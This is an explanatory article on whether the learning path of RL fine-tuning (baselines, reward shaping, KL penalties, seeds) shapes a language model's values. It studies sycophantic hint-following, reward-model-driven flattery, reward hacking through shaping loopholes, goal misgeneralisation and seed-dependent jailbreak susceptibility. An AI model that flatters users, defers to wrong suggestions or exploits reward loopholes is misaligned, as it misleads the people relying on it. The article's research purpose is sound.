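# Does the learning path of RL fine-tuning determine which values a model ends up with?

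## What the question asks, and what would count as evidence

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning is a late stage in training a large language model. The model writes answers to prompts, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more probable. This stage comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and usually after a round of training in which it imitates example answers. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), the grader is a second model, the reward model, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the grader is a program that can check the answer, for instance by comparing it with the known solution to an arithmetic problem. Lambert (2026) reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RL takes up a growing share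 of the computing used to train the leading models.

Developers can give the reward at the end of a response or in parts along the way, start with easy prompts or hard ones, and keep the model close to its starting point or let it move further away. Many of these choices don't change which behaviour would earn the most reward, but they do affect how fast a model learns. The dispute is over whether they also affect the values it ends up with, and through those values how it acts in new situations, how honest it is and how easily a user can exploit it. If they do, two companies could train on the same reward and ship models with different values, and neither would find out from its reward curves. Otherwise, a developer can choose among them on cost alone.

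### One round of training

A round starts with a prompt x from the training set. The model writes several responses to it, which differ because the model chooses each word partly by chance. The grader gives each response y a reward. The algorithm then subtracts a baseline, often the average reward of the responses to that prompt, to get each response's advantage, A. Suppose that two of eight responses are correct, and that correct responses get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The average is 0.25, so the correct responses have an advantage of +0.75 and the others −0.25. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The next round starts with the updated model.

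RL researchers use the word policy for the model seen as a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. The policy gradient, the formula behind the update, is then:

∇J(θ) = E[ A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x; θ) ]

Here θ stands for the parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and π(y | x; θ) is the probability that the policy gives to response y after prompt x. J(θ) is the average reward that the policy receives on the training prompts. ∇ marks a gradient, the direction of parameter change that raises a quantity fastest, so ∇ log π(y | x; θ) is the direction that makes y more probable. The advantage determines whether the update goes along that direction or against it, and how far. E is an average over the training prompts and over responses that the current policy generates. A response that the model never generates therefore contributes nothing to the update,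 so what the model learns next depends on what it already tends to do.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so an algorithm can give each token its own advantage. The rule for dividing the reward among tokens is called credit assignment. The two algorithms that come up most often are GRPO (group relative policy optimization) and PPO (proximal policy optimization). GRPO compares responses to the same prompt and gives every token in a response the same advantage. PPO usually trains an additional network to predict the remaining reward, so each token gets a different advantage.

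Most RLHF includes a KL penalty, which subtracts β · KL(π ‖ π₀) from the reward. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model π₀, normally a frozen copy of the model from before RL. A large β keeps the policy close to that copy, and a small β lets it move further away to increase reward. According to *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026), most current RLVR recipes omit the penalty, while earlier ones set β to 0.04 or 0.001.

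### Why the reward cannot fix the values

A value here means a stable disposition to favour some outcomes over others, and the evidence for it is how a model behaves in situations that training did not cover. (In RL textbooks, a "value function" is a forecast of future reward, more clearly called an "expected-return estimate".) This definition doesn't cover what a model feels or intends. It also means that we can't infer a model's values from its training score, as the following invented example shows.

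A model could be trained on quiz questions in which the user always suggests the right answer, such as "What is 17 × 6? I think it's 102." The grader gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer. One policy calculates the answer, and another agrees with whatever the user suggests. Both give the same responses on every training prompt, so they earn the same reward and incur the same KL penalty. More training on such prompts cannot separate them. Their answers differ only when the user's suggestion is wrong, such as "I think it's 112."

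The agreeing policy is also the more exploitable of the two, meaning that a user or attacker can more easily push the model into behaviour that training was not meant to produce. Anyone can get any answer from it by suggesting that answer. The goal "agree with the user" fits the definition of a proxy goal in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), because it leads to much the same best behaviour as the true goal in most training situations but to radically different behaviour in some new ones.

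The two policies tie only if the model makes no mistakes in its sums. If it gets one sum in twenty wrong, working out the answer earns 0.95 on average, while agreeing earns 1. The higher reward for agreeing is then enough to explain the outcome, without a theory of learning paths.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) describe an experiment similar to the quiz in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. They trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic and put a suggested answer in the prompt. The suggestion was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the run, and the reward depended only on whether the model chose the correct letter. After 100 updates, they tested each model on 512 questions, showing each question once with each of two wrong suggestions. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion.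 For the other models, including a control trained without suggestions, changing the suggestion had almost no effect. This pattern makes sense because, with four options, a suggestion that is right a quarter of the time carries no information.

Soubki and colleagues use the word "trait" for any measurable property of a model's outputs or internal activity, whether or not the reward targets it. They show that when a trait is a property of the response itself, each update changes its average level by the covariance between the trait and the factor by which the update multiplies each response's probability. Agreement with the hints rises because it is correlated with correctness. However, the experiment does not isolate the learning path, because runs with different hint accuracies also have different training prompts. In addition, a model that follows every hint earns only about half the available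 reward when half the hints are right, so that run had not come near its optimum.

*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, by the research group Geodesic, gives a cleaner mathematical example of equal training performance. In it, a policy mixes three internal patterns. One mostly fails. The other two succeed equally often in training, but only one of them also succeeds elsewhere. Runs that begin with different shares of these two patterns have identical learning curves, but only the run that begins with more of the pattern that also succeeds elsewhere performs well outside training. Geodesic offers this as an aid to intuition, not as proof about language models. Many different motives may be compatible with the same learning curve. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* lists the pursuit of reward for its own sake, a bundle of context-dependent habits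 and an almost arbitrary long-term goal among the candidates.

### Three kinds of change to training

Some changes, such as subtracting a baseline, do not change even the expected update. The probabilities of all responses must add up to one, so ∇ log π averages to zero over the policy's own responses, and any baseline that does not depend on the response drops out of the average, as Lambert shows. GRPO's group average breaks this condition slightly because it includes the response being scored, but this only shortens the expected update, by an eighth in a group of eight. A baseline does change the noise in each step, so an actual run, which has a limited number of steps, can still take a different course.

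Other changes alter the updates but keep the same optimum, meaning the policy or set of policies that scores highest on the training objective. Potential-based shaping assigns a score to every state, such as a half-written solution, and adds the change in that score to the reward at each step. Over a whole episode, these additions cancel. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Varying the KL penalty on a schedule also keeps the optimum, provided that the penalty's strength β and the reference model end at fixed settings. A less obvious case is the reference reset, in which developers replace the reference model with the current model partway through training. An argument in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) implies that k stages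 with resets at strength β have the same optimum as one stage at β/k.

A change to training can leave the optimum the same and still alter which policy a run finds, because the optimum can be a set of policies. In the quiz, that set includes both the calculating policy and the agreeing policy. The KL penalty does single out one best policy, and *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) restates a known formula for it. But developers compute the penalty on training prompts, so the best policy is unique only on those prompts.

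Some changes look technical but alter the objective. For example, a bonus for each line of working encourages the model to write more lines. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures of reward shaping to extra rewards that were not potential-based. GRPO makes a subtler change by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards after subtracting their average. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, showed that this division changes what the algorithm maximises. Plain policy-gradient training raises the probability p of a correct answer, averaged over questions. GRPO, with large groups, in effect raises the average of 2·arcsin(√p). The slope of that function is about 10 at p = 1 per cent and 2 at p = 50 per cent, so a small gain on a question the model almost always fails counts five times as much as the same gain on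 one it gets right half the time.

Whether this moves the optimum depends on the model. If the model can learn to answer every question correctly every time, both objectives have the same best policy, as Davis and Recht point out. If improving on one question makes it worse on another, the best policies can differ. A KL penalty makes agreement even harder, because the best policy under the penalty normally still gets some answers wrong, and how often depends on the scale of the reward. Vojnovic and Yun worked out the stationary policy of GRPO with its penalty and found that it combines the reward and the reference model by a different rule from standard RLHF. With groups of two responses, GRPO takes into account which one scored higher but not by how much. Recovering the RLHF rule requires both dropping the division and correcting the form of the KL penalty.

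### Three tests for an experiment

An experiment that bears on the question should pass three tests.

1. Is the optimum really the same in the runs under comparison?
2. Did the researchers compare the runs at equal reward and at equal distance from the reference model?
3. Did they measure behaviour outside the training situations, and over several seeds?

A bare comparison of GRPO with PPO already struggles with the first, for the reasons just given.

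Comparing runs at equal reward matters because a run at 70 per cent correct and a run at 90 per cent may just be at different stages of the same learning path. The case for also matching their distance from the base model comes from work on forgetting, the loss of old skills during new training. *RL's Razor* (2025) attributes forgetting to the KL divergence from the base policy on the new task, whatever algorithm produced it. A method that seems to cause less forgetting may therefore just have moved the model less. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a looser link, a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and datasets, which would account for roughly a quarter of the variation. Matching the distance therefore removes one possible explanation for a difference between runs, but not all of them. Two models can also differ even when their visible behaviour matches. In *Similar Models Learn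 Differently* (2026), models with matching capability, instruction following and refusal of harmful requests still diverged under identical further training.

Because of how a value is defined, the evidence must include behaviour outside training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) observed agents from over 100 training sequences in over 250 environments that training had not included, which shows how thorough such evidence can be, at least for RL agents in simulated environments.

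Seeds are the numbers that fix a run's random choices, such as the order of the data. Runs that differ only in seed show how much results vary when the recipe stays the same. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), such runs varied about twice as much as the usual error bar, which ignores retraining, would suggest. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) measured how far models agreed with a political party and reports a typical spread between seeds of 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and the training stages, so a noise estimate from one set-up does not carry over to the next. Rare failures are even harder to measure. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) compared ways of stopping misbehaviour learned in RL from spreading to other prompts. Only one worked in every seed, and any of the others could have looked effective in a single lucky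 run.

### Path dependence and basins

Path dependence is the sensitivity of the final model's behaviour to the details and order of training, with the objective held fixed. The spread between runs that differ only in random seed gives the noise level against which to judge a change of recipe. A wide spread is also itself a sign of path dependence, though this kind gives developers little help in steering the outcome. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that models trained with the same recipe can differ in which jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safety training) work on them.

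The learning path might affect a model's values through basins. Each setting of a model's parameters is a point in a space with billions of dimensions, and a basin is a region of that space from which training leads to the same family of solutions. If early updates move a run into one basin, later updates may never move it out. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the word differently, for a region within which random changes to the parameters barely change performance and beyond which performance collapses. Two quiz models could share a basin in this second sense, with equal scores throughout, and still respond differently to a wrong suggestion.

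There are three competing answers. The first is that the objective determines the model's final values, so any run that gets close enough to the optimum ends with the same dispositions, and rewards, credit assignment and schedule affect only how long that takes. The second is that the path determines them, because many solutions score equally or almost equally well, and the order, size and noise of the updates determine which one the model reaches. The third is that they are set before RL begins, because training mostly amplifies dispositions that the starting model already has. On this view, when two habits are equally rewarded, the one that is stronger at the start tends to win.

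## The case that the objective decides and the path only changes the speed

The view that the objective decides a model's final values rests mostly on mathematics. A short proof shows that adding any of a large family of extra rewards leaves the best policies unchanged. Under a KL penalty, the best policy depends on the reward, the reference model and β, but not on the order of training. Experiments on small networks suggest that even when many solutions score equally well, ordinary training selects among them in much the same way whatever its settings. Someone who accepts this view would focus on the reward rather than the training schedule.

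### Extra rewards that cancel

Extra rewards can teach an agent the wrong behavior. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for progress along the way. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues recount in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) that the agent learned to ride in small circles, collecting the progress reward repeatedly without reaching the goal.

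Potential-based shaping closes this loophole by charging as much for losing ground as it pays for gaining it. If Φ(s) is the score, or potential, of state s, a move from s to s′ earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, the discount factor, is a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

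The potentials in between cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. In an endless task with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the term γ^T·Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero. In a task that ends, the designer sets the final potential to zero. Either way, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on where the episode starts, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. The same argument works from any later state s. The best return available after any action in s shifts by −Φ(s), so the best action doesn't change.

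*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows the converse, that no other change of this kind is safe in every environment, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive constant. A different bonus may be harmless in a particular task, but showing this requires further assumptions about it.

Suppose a language model writes a solution in three steps, with γ = 1 and a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. The potentials are 0 at the start, 0.3 after the first step, 0.7 after the second and 0 at the end. The shaped rewards are then 0.3, 0.4 and 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, which add up to 1, the same total as without shaping. A solution that has the same first two steps but a wrong final answer gets 0.3, 0.4 and −0.7, which add up to 0. A correct solution still earns 1 more than a failed one, but the model now gets a reward immediately after a good first step.

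The result is even stronger for the policy-gradient methods used on language models. From any point in a response, the remaining extra rewards add up to minus the current potential, which does not depend on the next token. This sum therefore acts as a baseline and drops out of the expected update. If an algorithm credits each token with the full sum of later rewards, shaping changes the noise in its updates but not their expected value. If it compares only the total rewards of responses to the same prompt, as GRPO does in its basic form, the noise is also unchanged, because the extra total is the same for every response and subtracting the group average removes it.

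### A single best policy under the KL penalty

For a single prompt, RLHF maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y)·r(y) − β·KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the sum runs over all possible responses y, and r(y) is the reward. Now define a candidate policy

π*(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for r(y) and putting the result into J gives

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*)

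The term β·log Z is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the only policy that maximizes the objective. Potential-based shaping does not change π*, because adding the same amount to the reward of every response changes only Z.

We can use the formula to calculate how often to expect an unwanted behaviour. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak essay. The reference model gives an honest answer with probability 0.8 and a flattering one with probability 0.2, and the reward model scores them 1.0 and 1.5. At the optimum, the odds of flattery against honesty are 0.25 × exp(0.5/β). The model therefore flatters about 40 per cent of the time when β is 0.5 and about 65 per cent when β is 0.25. The two answers are equally likely when β is about 0.36.

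The final β therefore matters a great deal. But a run that starts at 0.5 and ends at 0.25 has the same optimum as one that stays at 0.25, and on this view both end up flattering 65 per cent of the time. If two models differ in how much they flatter, the cause should be the reward, the final β or the reference model. If a reward model scores flattery half a point too high, the fix should be to correct the reward model rather than change the schedule.

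This view therefore offers only limited reassurance. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that potential-based shaping protects a task reward the designer already knows and trusts. In RLHF, the reward model is a proxy for a goal that nobody has managed to write down. Keeping the reward model's optimum fixed does not ensure that training serves that goal, and if developers retrain the reward model during the run, there is no fixed optimum to keep.

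### When many solutions tie

The formula for π* covers only the training prompts, and the two quiz policies tie on those. Anyone who claims that the path makes no difference therefore needs a reason to expect different paths to lead to the same one.

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compares stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way of training a network in small steps on random batches of data, with random sampling. The sampling procedure draws all the parameters at random, keeps the network if it fits the training data, and repeats. It would find some ways of generalising far more often than others, because far more parameter settings produce them. If SGD finds each of them about as often, then training resembles updating a fixed prior over functions on the data and sampling from the result, and the details of the path have little effect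 on which function the network learns.

To test this, Mingard and colleagues trained a small network a million times to tell odd from even handwritten digits. Each run used the same 10,000 training images and stopped when the network made no errors on them. They then recorded how each trained network labelled the same 100 test images, which can be labelled in about 10³⁰ ways. They approximated the random draws with a method that is exact for infinitely wide networks. Only 913 labellings appeared in both groups, but these accounted for 97.70 per cent of the trained networks and 99.96 per cent of the random draws. The match also held, though less closely in some cases, for other architectures, for clothing images and film reviews, and for several variants of SGD.

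Their explanation is that the probabilities of different solutions vary over hundreds of orders of magnitude. If one solution takes up vastly more of the parameter space than the others, almost any training path will reach it. By the same reasoning, the path matters more when two solutions take up similar amounts of space. Nobody knows which of these cases describes, say, honesty and flattery in a large language model.

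The two probabilities also agreed only roughly, typically to within a factor of ten for the common labellings. That is remarkably close on a scale of 10³⁰, but it would still allow a disposition to appear in 5 per cent of runs under one recipe and 30 per cent under another. Mingard and colleagues saw smaller effects of this kind. Raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the average test error from 1.13 to 2.67 per cent, and quadrupling the learning rate then lowered it to 2.14 per cent. When they randomised a fifth of the training labels, the two methods agreed much less. The labellings found by both still made up 99.3 per cent of the random draws, but only 24.3 per cent of the trained networks. Human preference data is noisy too, so this may be the more relevant case for RLHF.

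*Neural Redshift* (2024) calls the evidence for the sampling picture preliminary, and later experiments have challenged it more directly. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) compared 2,000 networks trained by SGD with 2,000 drawn at random, keeping only random networks that correctly classified the 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. When the starting weights were drawn evenly from between −1 and 1, the trained networks got 83.6 per cent of the test images right and the random ones 82.8 per cent, as the sampling picture predicts. But weights that large produce tiny gradients once the network classifies the training images correctly, so learning nearly stops. With properly scaled starting weights, the trained networks reached 96.3 per cent, while the random networks' accuracy hardly changed.

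This change moved accuracy on new images by almost 13 points without altering the data or the set of networks that fit them. A defender of the objective view can correctly reply that the badly scaled runs had not finished minimising their loss. Peleg and Hein also found that making the network wider improved the trained networks but left the randomly drawn ones mostly unchanged, which is harder to explain that way. This suggests that SGD has its own bias toward some of the solutions that fit. However, drawing networks at random is so slow that they could only use tiny training sets.

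Theory does not settle the matter. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network that reconstructs a matrix from too few measurements. They proved that drawing weights at random until they fit the data works less well as the network gets wider, until it does no better than ignoring the data. For linear networks, they also proved that this method improves with depth until it is perfect. Gradient descent did well throughout their experiments. Whether the path affects the result may therefore depend on the network's width and depth.

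These networks were not language models and were not trained with RL. They also started from random weights, whereas RL fine-tuning starts from a model that already has tendencies from pretraining. If fine-tuning does resemble sampling from a prior, that prior is presumably centred on the starting model, which would then explain much of the outcome otherwise attributed to the objective.

### Where the cancellation fails

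The shaping theorem has conditions that are easy to break in practice. One is that the potential must be zero at the end of an episode. Otherwise, a leftover term, γ^T·Φ(s_T), depends on where the episode ends, which the agent can influence. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. Plain answers are right 90 per cent of the time and have a final potential of 0.2, while polished answers are right 60 per cent of the time and have a final potential of 0.8. With γ = 1 and a starting potential of 0 for both, plain answers average 1.1 and polished ones 1.4, so the less accurate policy now has the higher return. Forbes and colleagues credit Grześ (2017) with the fix of setting the potential to zero at the last step, wherever the episode ends. Bahrpeyma warns that a learned potential won't meet this condition by itself, so developers have to impose it.

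Clipping, which cuts off rewards beyond some limit, can also keep the step rewards from cancelling out. In the three-step example, suppose the training code raises any step reward below −0.5 to −0.5. The failed solution now earns 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.2 instead of 0. If the model can also abandon a solution and start again, it gains 0.2 each time, and six restarts earn more than a correct answer does, much as the bicycle earned reward by riding in circles.

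Normalising rewards by dividing them all by the same positive constant keeps the ranking of policies, although under a KL penalty it has the same effect as multiplying β by that constant. If the divisor changes partway through an episode, the plus and minus terms no longer cancel.

Other work has widened the set of safe changes. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) showed that the potential may itself change during training, as long as each move uses the potential at the time the agent leaves one state and the potential at the time it arrives in the next. An algorithm that stores old experience and later updates only one of these two values loses the guarantee. Forbes and colleagues extended the theorem to bonuses that depend on the agent's whole history, such as a reward for visiting unfamiliar places. Their simplest method gives the bonus during the episode and subtracts all of it at the last step,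 with an adjustment for discounting. This works only if a bonus does not depend on the agent's later actions.

In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Forbes, Wang and colleagues do without potentials. They require only that every originally optimal action stays tied for best and every other action stays worse, so the total bonus may depend on what the agent does. Their method enforces this with the agent's own estimates of future reward, so in practice it depends on how accurate those estimates are. An earlier method from Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015), which turns any ordinary reward into a potential-based one, was also meant to preserve the optimal policy, but Behboudian and colleagues (2022) proved that it can change it.

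### Shaping as a different starting point

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gave a second account of what shaping does, and it is less comfortable for the objective view. The proof concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table with an expected-return estimate, or Q-value, for every action in every state. One learner receives shaping rewards and starts from some table Q₀. Another receives no shaping rewards, but its table starts at Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). After a move from s to s′ with reward r, the first learner corrects its entry in proportion to

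r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ·max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

The second learner's table already contains the potentials, and its correction is exactly the same as the first learner's. Given the same experience, the two tables therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Any learner that chooses by comparing actions will behave identically in both cases.

In this setting, then, shaping is equivalent to changing the initialisation, so it is harmless only if that change is harmless. When Q-learning uses a table, the starting estimates don't affect the final result as long as the algorithm keeps trying every action and gradually makes smaller corrections. They can still greatly affect speed. Wiewiora notes that estimates that start too low can make the time to find a goal grow exponentially with the number of states and actions, while optimistic estimates keep it polynomial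 when the environment is deterministic. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) found that even an ideal potential helps only if it suits the starting estimates. In deep RL, where neural networks replace the table, they also got measurably better results by adding a constant to the potential, which should make no difference in the idealised theory.

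The equivalence does not carry over cleanly to neural networks. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls its conditions "unrealistically strict", and Devlin and Kudenko proved that it fails for potentials that change over time. The concern about starting points does carry over. Peleg and Hein changed only the scale of the starting weights, and their trained networks generalised differently. For a network, proving that a change preserves the optimum does not show that the change's effects fade.

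### How near the optimum a run has to get

All of these theorems describe the best policy, but real runs stop before they reach it. Forbes, Wang and colleagues tested three earlier methods that leave the best policy unchanged on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards are very rare. None did better than an ordinary exploration bonus, which lacks that guarantee. Policy-gradient training also learns only from responses the model writes, so if the best answer is rare enough, a run may settle on another one and stay there for any affordable length of training.

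By the KL formula, a policy's score falls short of the maximum by β·KL(π ‖ π*), so a small shortfall guarantees that the policy is close to π* only if β is fairly large. In the essay example with β at 0.25, the highest possible score is about 1.206. A model that still flatters 40 per cent of the time, instead of 65, scores about 1.175. The flattery rate differs by 25 percentage points, but the score differs by less than 3 per cent, which a developer could easily miss on a noisy training curve.

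With a smaller β, the constraint almost disappears. Suppose a policy has a shortfall of 0.01 on some prompt. At β = 0.25, it could give one answer every time only if the best policy gives that answer at least 96 per cent of the time. At β = 0.001, a value from earlier RLVR recipes, it could always give an answer that the best policy gives about once in 22,000 times. Most RLVR now has no penalty, so the objective doesn't distinguish between responses with the same reward, even on the training prompts.

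## The case that the path decides

An objective that ranks two responses equally doesn't determine how often the model gives each one. On the view that the path decides, this depends on which habits form first, which responses the model happens to sample and how strongly each update reinforces those responses. Some supporters argue from how neural networks learn, while others have proved results about policies small enough to analyse completely.

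### Habits that form early

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) describes a world with high path dependence. Structures that form early in training would survive to the end, they would differ between runs, and small changes to the training process would alter how the final model behaves in new situations. The order of training stages would matter too. To predict the result, a researcher would have to work out what the network learns first, then what it learns given that, and so on. In a world with low path dependence, runs would produce similar models, and late training would often replace what early training had built. Hebbar and Hubinger remain mostly agnostic about which world we are in, and wrote the post partly to encourage experiments.

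One proposed mechanism is that a feature learned early can remove the pressure to learn another feature that does the same job. For example, suppose a model is trained using RL with a group baseline on the quiz in which the user's suggestion is always right, and it learns to agree with users before it learns to multiply. All eight responses to a prompt are then correct, so the group average is 1, every advantage is 0, and the reward no longer pushes the model to learn multiplication. The same would happen in reverse if the model learned to multiply first, since it would then have no pressure to learn to agree with users.

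Hebbar and Hubinger also suggest that a task may have several stable internal representations. One network might store the fact that apples are red in two neurons, and another in an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. If both arrangements are stable, further training will undo a small push from one towards the other, but a large enough push will last. Some skills may also need several parts that are useless on their own, which would make these skills hard to learn unless earlier training had already built most of the parts.

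Other mechanisms would reduce path dependence. A network sometimes replaces makeshift rules with a better general method late in training, which would erase early differences. Solutions that look very different may also be connected by a route along which performance stays high, so a run can move from one to the other. Comments on the post add evidence for both sides. Language models of many sizes form induction heads, which help them continue repeated patterns, at around the same point in training. But in RL, runs that differ only in random seed often give quite different results. One commenter suggests asking how path-dependent a particular training process is, instead of seeking one answer for all of machine learning.

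Another commenter expects RL to be more path-dependent than ordinary supervised learning, because in RL the model's behaviour influences its own training data. If two RL runs start to behave differently, they train on different responses, so the gap between them can grow. Supervised runs train on the same answers even after they diverge, which tends to pull them back together.

### Reward as reinforcement

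Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, objects to describing reward as a trained agent's goal. Turner argues that reward in policy-gradient training strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action: "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Suppose a developer rewards an AI whenever it puts trash in a can. The computations behind that action probably concern recognising and moving trash, so the update strengthens those. It would strengthen a plan to obtain reward only if such a plan had already helped produce the action.

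Turner also argues that theorems about reaching the optimal policy don't apply to realistic agents, because the theorems require far more exploration than such agents would do. If human learning were sure to find the most rewarding behaviour, everyone would end up addicted to drugs. Most people avoid addiction by not trying drugs. An agent that tried every possible action in the real world would also soon destroy itself.

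If Turner is right, two reward schemes with the same optimum can still produce different values, because they reinforce different computations during training. Turner mentions reward shaping as the most prominent case of a reward that differs from what its designer ultimately wants. But potential-based shaping is a poor example of the path making a difference, because with plain policy gradient it strengthens the same computations on average as the unshaped reward. Two schemes can lead to different values only if their updates differ, either on average or in their noise.

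The essay presents an argument but no experiments. Turner says that starting RL from a pretrained language model changes which computations are available to reinforce, but does not analyse that case, which is the one that matters most for RL fine-tuning.

### Two runs with the same expected update

A baseline can change what happens in a run, even though it doesn't change the expected update. Suppose a model has two possible responses to a prompt, with rewards of 1 and 0.7, and starts by giving each half the time. Each response has a score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. The model samples one response per update, and the step size is 1. If the sampled response has probability p and reward r, and the baseline is b, the policy gradient raises its score by (r − b)(1 − p) and lowers the other score by the same amount, so its log-odds rise by 2(r − b)(1 −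 p).

Suppose the model samples the worse response. With no baseline, the log-odds of that response rise by 0.7, so its probability goes from 0.5 to about 0.67. With a baseline of 0.85, the log-odds fall by 0.15, so its probability drops to about 0.46. The table gives the probability of the better response after one update.

| Response sampled | No baseline | Baseline of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Better (reward 1) | 0.73 | 0.54 |
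| Worse (reward 0.7) | 0.33 | 0.54 |

In both columns, the log-odds of the better response rise by 0.15 on average. With the baseline, they rise by that amount whichever response the model samples. Without it, a run has about a one in four chance of sampling the worse response three times in a row, after which the model gives that response 82 per cent of the time. Later samples of the better response can still reverse this, because that response earns a larger reward.

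If both responses earn a reward of 1, neither is better and only chance can separate them. The expected update is now zero with any baseline. With a baseline of 1, every actual update is zero too, so the model keeps its even split. With no baseline, the probability of the first response sampled jumps to 73 per cent, and later samples keep moving the split. Both runs earn full reward at every step, but they can end with very different habits. Changing the baseline therefore changes how much the model's behaviour depends on chance, but it doesn't let a developer choose in advance which response the model will favour.

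### Committing too early

The effect is larger for natural policy gradient, a forerunner of PPO that measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities. In the two-response example, it adds (r − b)/p to the score of the sampled response. With no baseline and rewards of 1 and 0.7, about a third of runs never sample the better response, however long training lasts.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Beyond variance reduction* that even a carefully chosen baseline can lead to this kind of failure. Their task has three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the policy initially chooses the best action about 0.6 per cent of the time. They ran natural policy gradient 15 times with each of several baselines. With the baseline that minimises the variance of the updates, some runs settled on the action worth 0.7. When they raised that baseline by half a point,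 all 15 runs moved towards the best action. When they lowered it by half a point, which gives the same variance as raising it, some runs again got stuck.

The reason is that the minimum-variance baseline can fall below 0.7. Sampling the middle action then makes it more probable, so the policy samples it again and reinforces it further. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 avoids this because sampling any action then raises the probability of the best one. Chung and colleagues proved that such a baseline leads to the best policy with probability 1, whereas the minimum-variance baseline has some chance of leading to a worse one. But to choose such a baseline, a developer would have to know roughly the rewards of the two best actions.

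A similar pattern appeared in a task with many steps, where an agent had to cross four rooms. Two nearby rooms contained goals worth 0.3 and 0.6, and the furthest contained one worth 1. Agents with low baselines settled into fixed behaviour sooner and tended to earn less. When the baseline was one point below the minimum-variance level, agents got stuck on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit.

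Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, introduced the committal rate, a measure of how fast an algorithm commits to one response. Suppose the policy samples the same response at every step. The committal rate is roughly the largest α for which the combined probability of all other responses shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^α, where t is the number of steps. They proved that an algorithm is guaranteed to reach the best policy only if this rate is at most 1 for every response worse than the best one.

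A short calculation shows why 1 is the threshold. If the chance of sampling something else at step t is 1/t², starting from step 2, the chance of never doing so is

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16) … = 1/2

If the probability of sampling a different response at step t is instead 1/t, starting at t = 2, the probability of not having sampled one by step T is 1/T. This shrinks to zero as T grows, so the policy is certain to try another response eventually.

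Plain policy gradient has a committal rate of exactly 1. For natural policy gradient without a baseline, the rate is infinite, because each repeated sample of a response multiplies its odds relative to every other response. Mei and colleagues also proved that an algorithm that commits equally fast to good and bad responses can't both be guaranteed to reach the best policy and have some chance of converging faster than 1/t. They argue that this explains why PPO is so sensitive to its random seed, and that running several seeds and keeping the best run is a sensible remedy. That works when failed runs earn less reward, but it doesn't help a developer choose between runs that earn the same reward and have different values.

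Subtracting the policy's current expected reward solves the problem in theory. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei, Chung and colleagues, 2023) proves that natural policy gradient with this baseline reaches the best policy with probability 1. As the probability of one response approaches 1, the baseline approaches that response's reward, so sampling it again has less and less effect. The baseline can't work by reducing variance, because the variance of the updates is unbounded with or without it.

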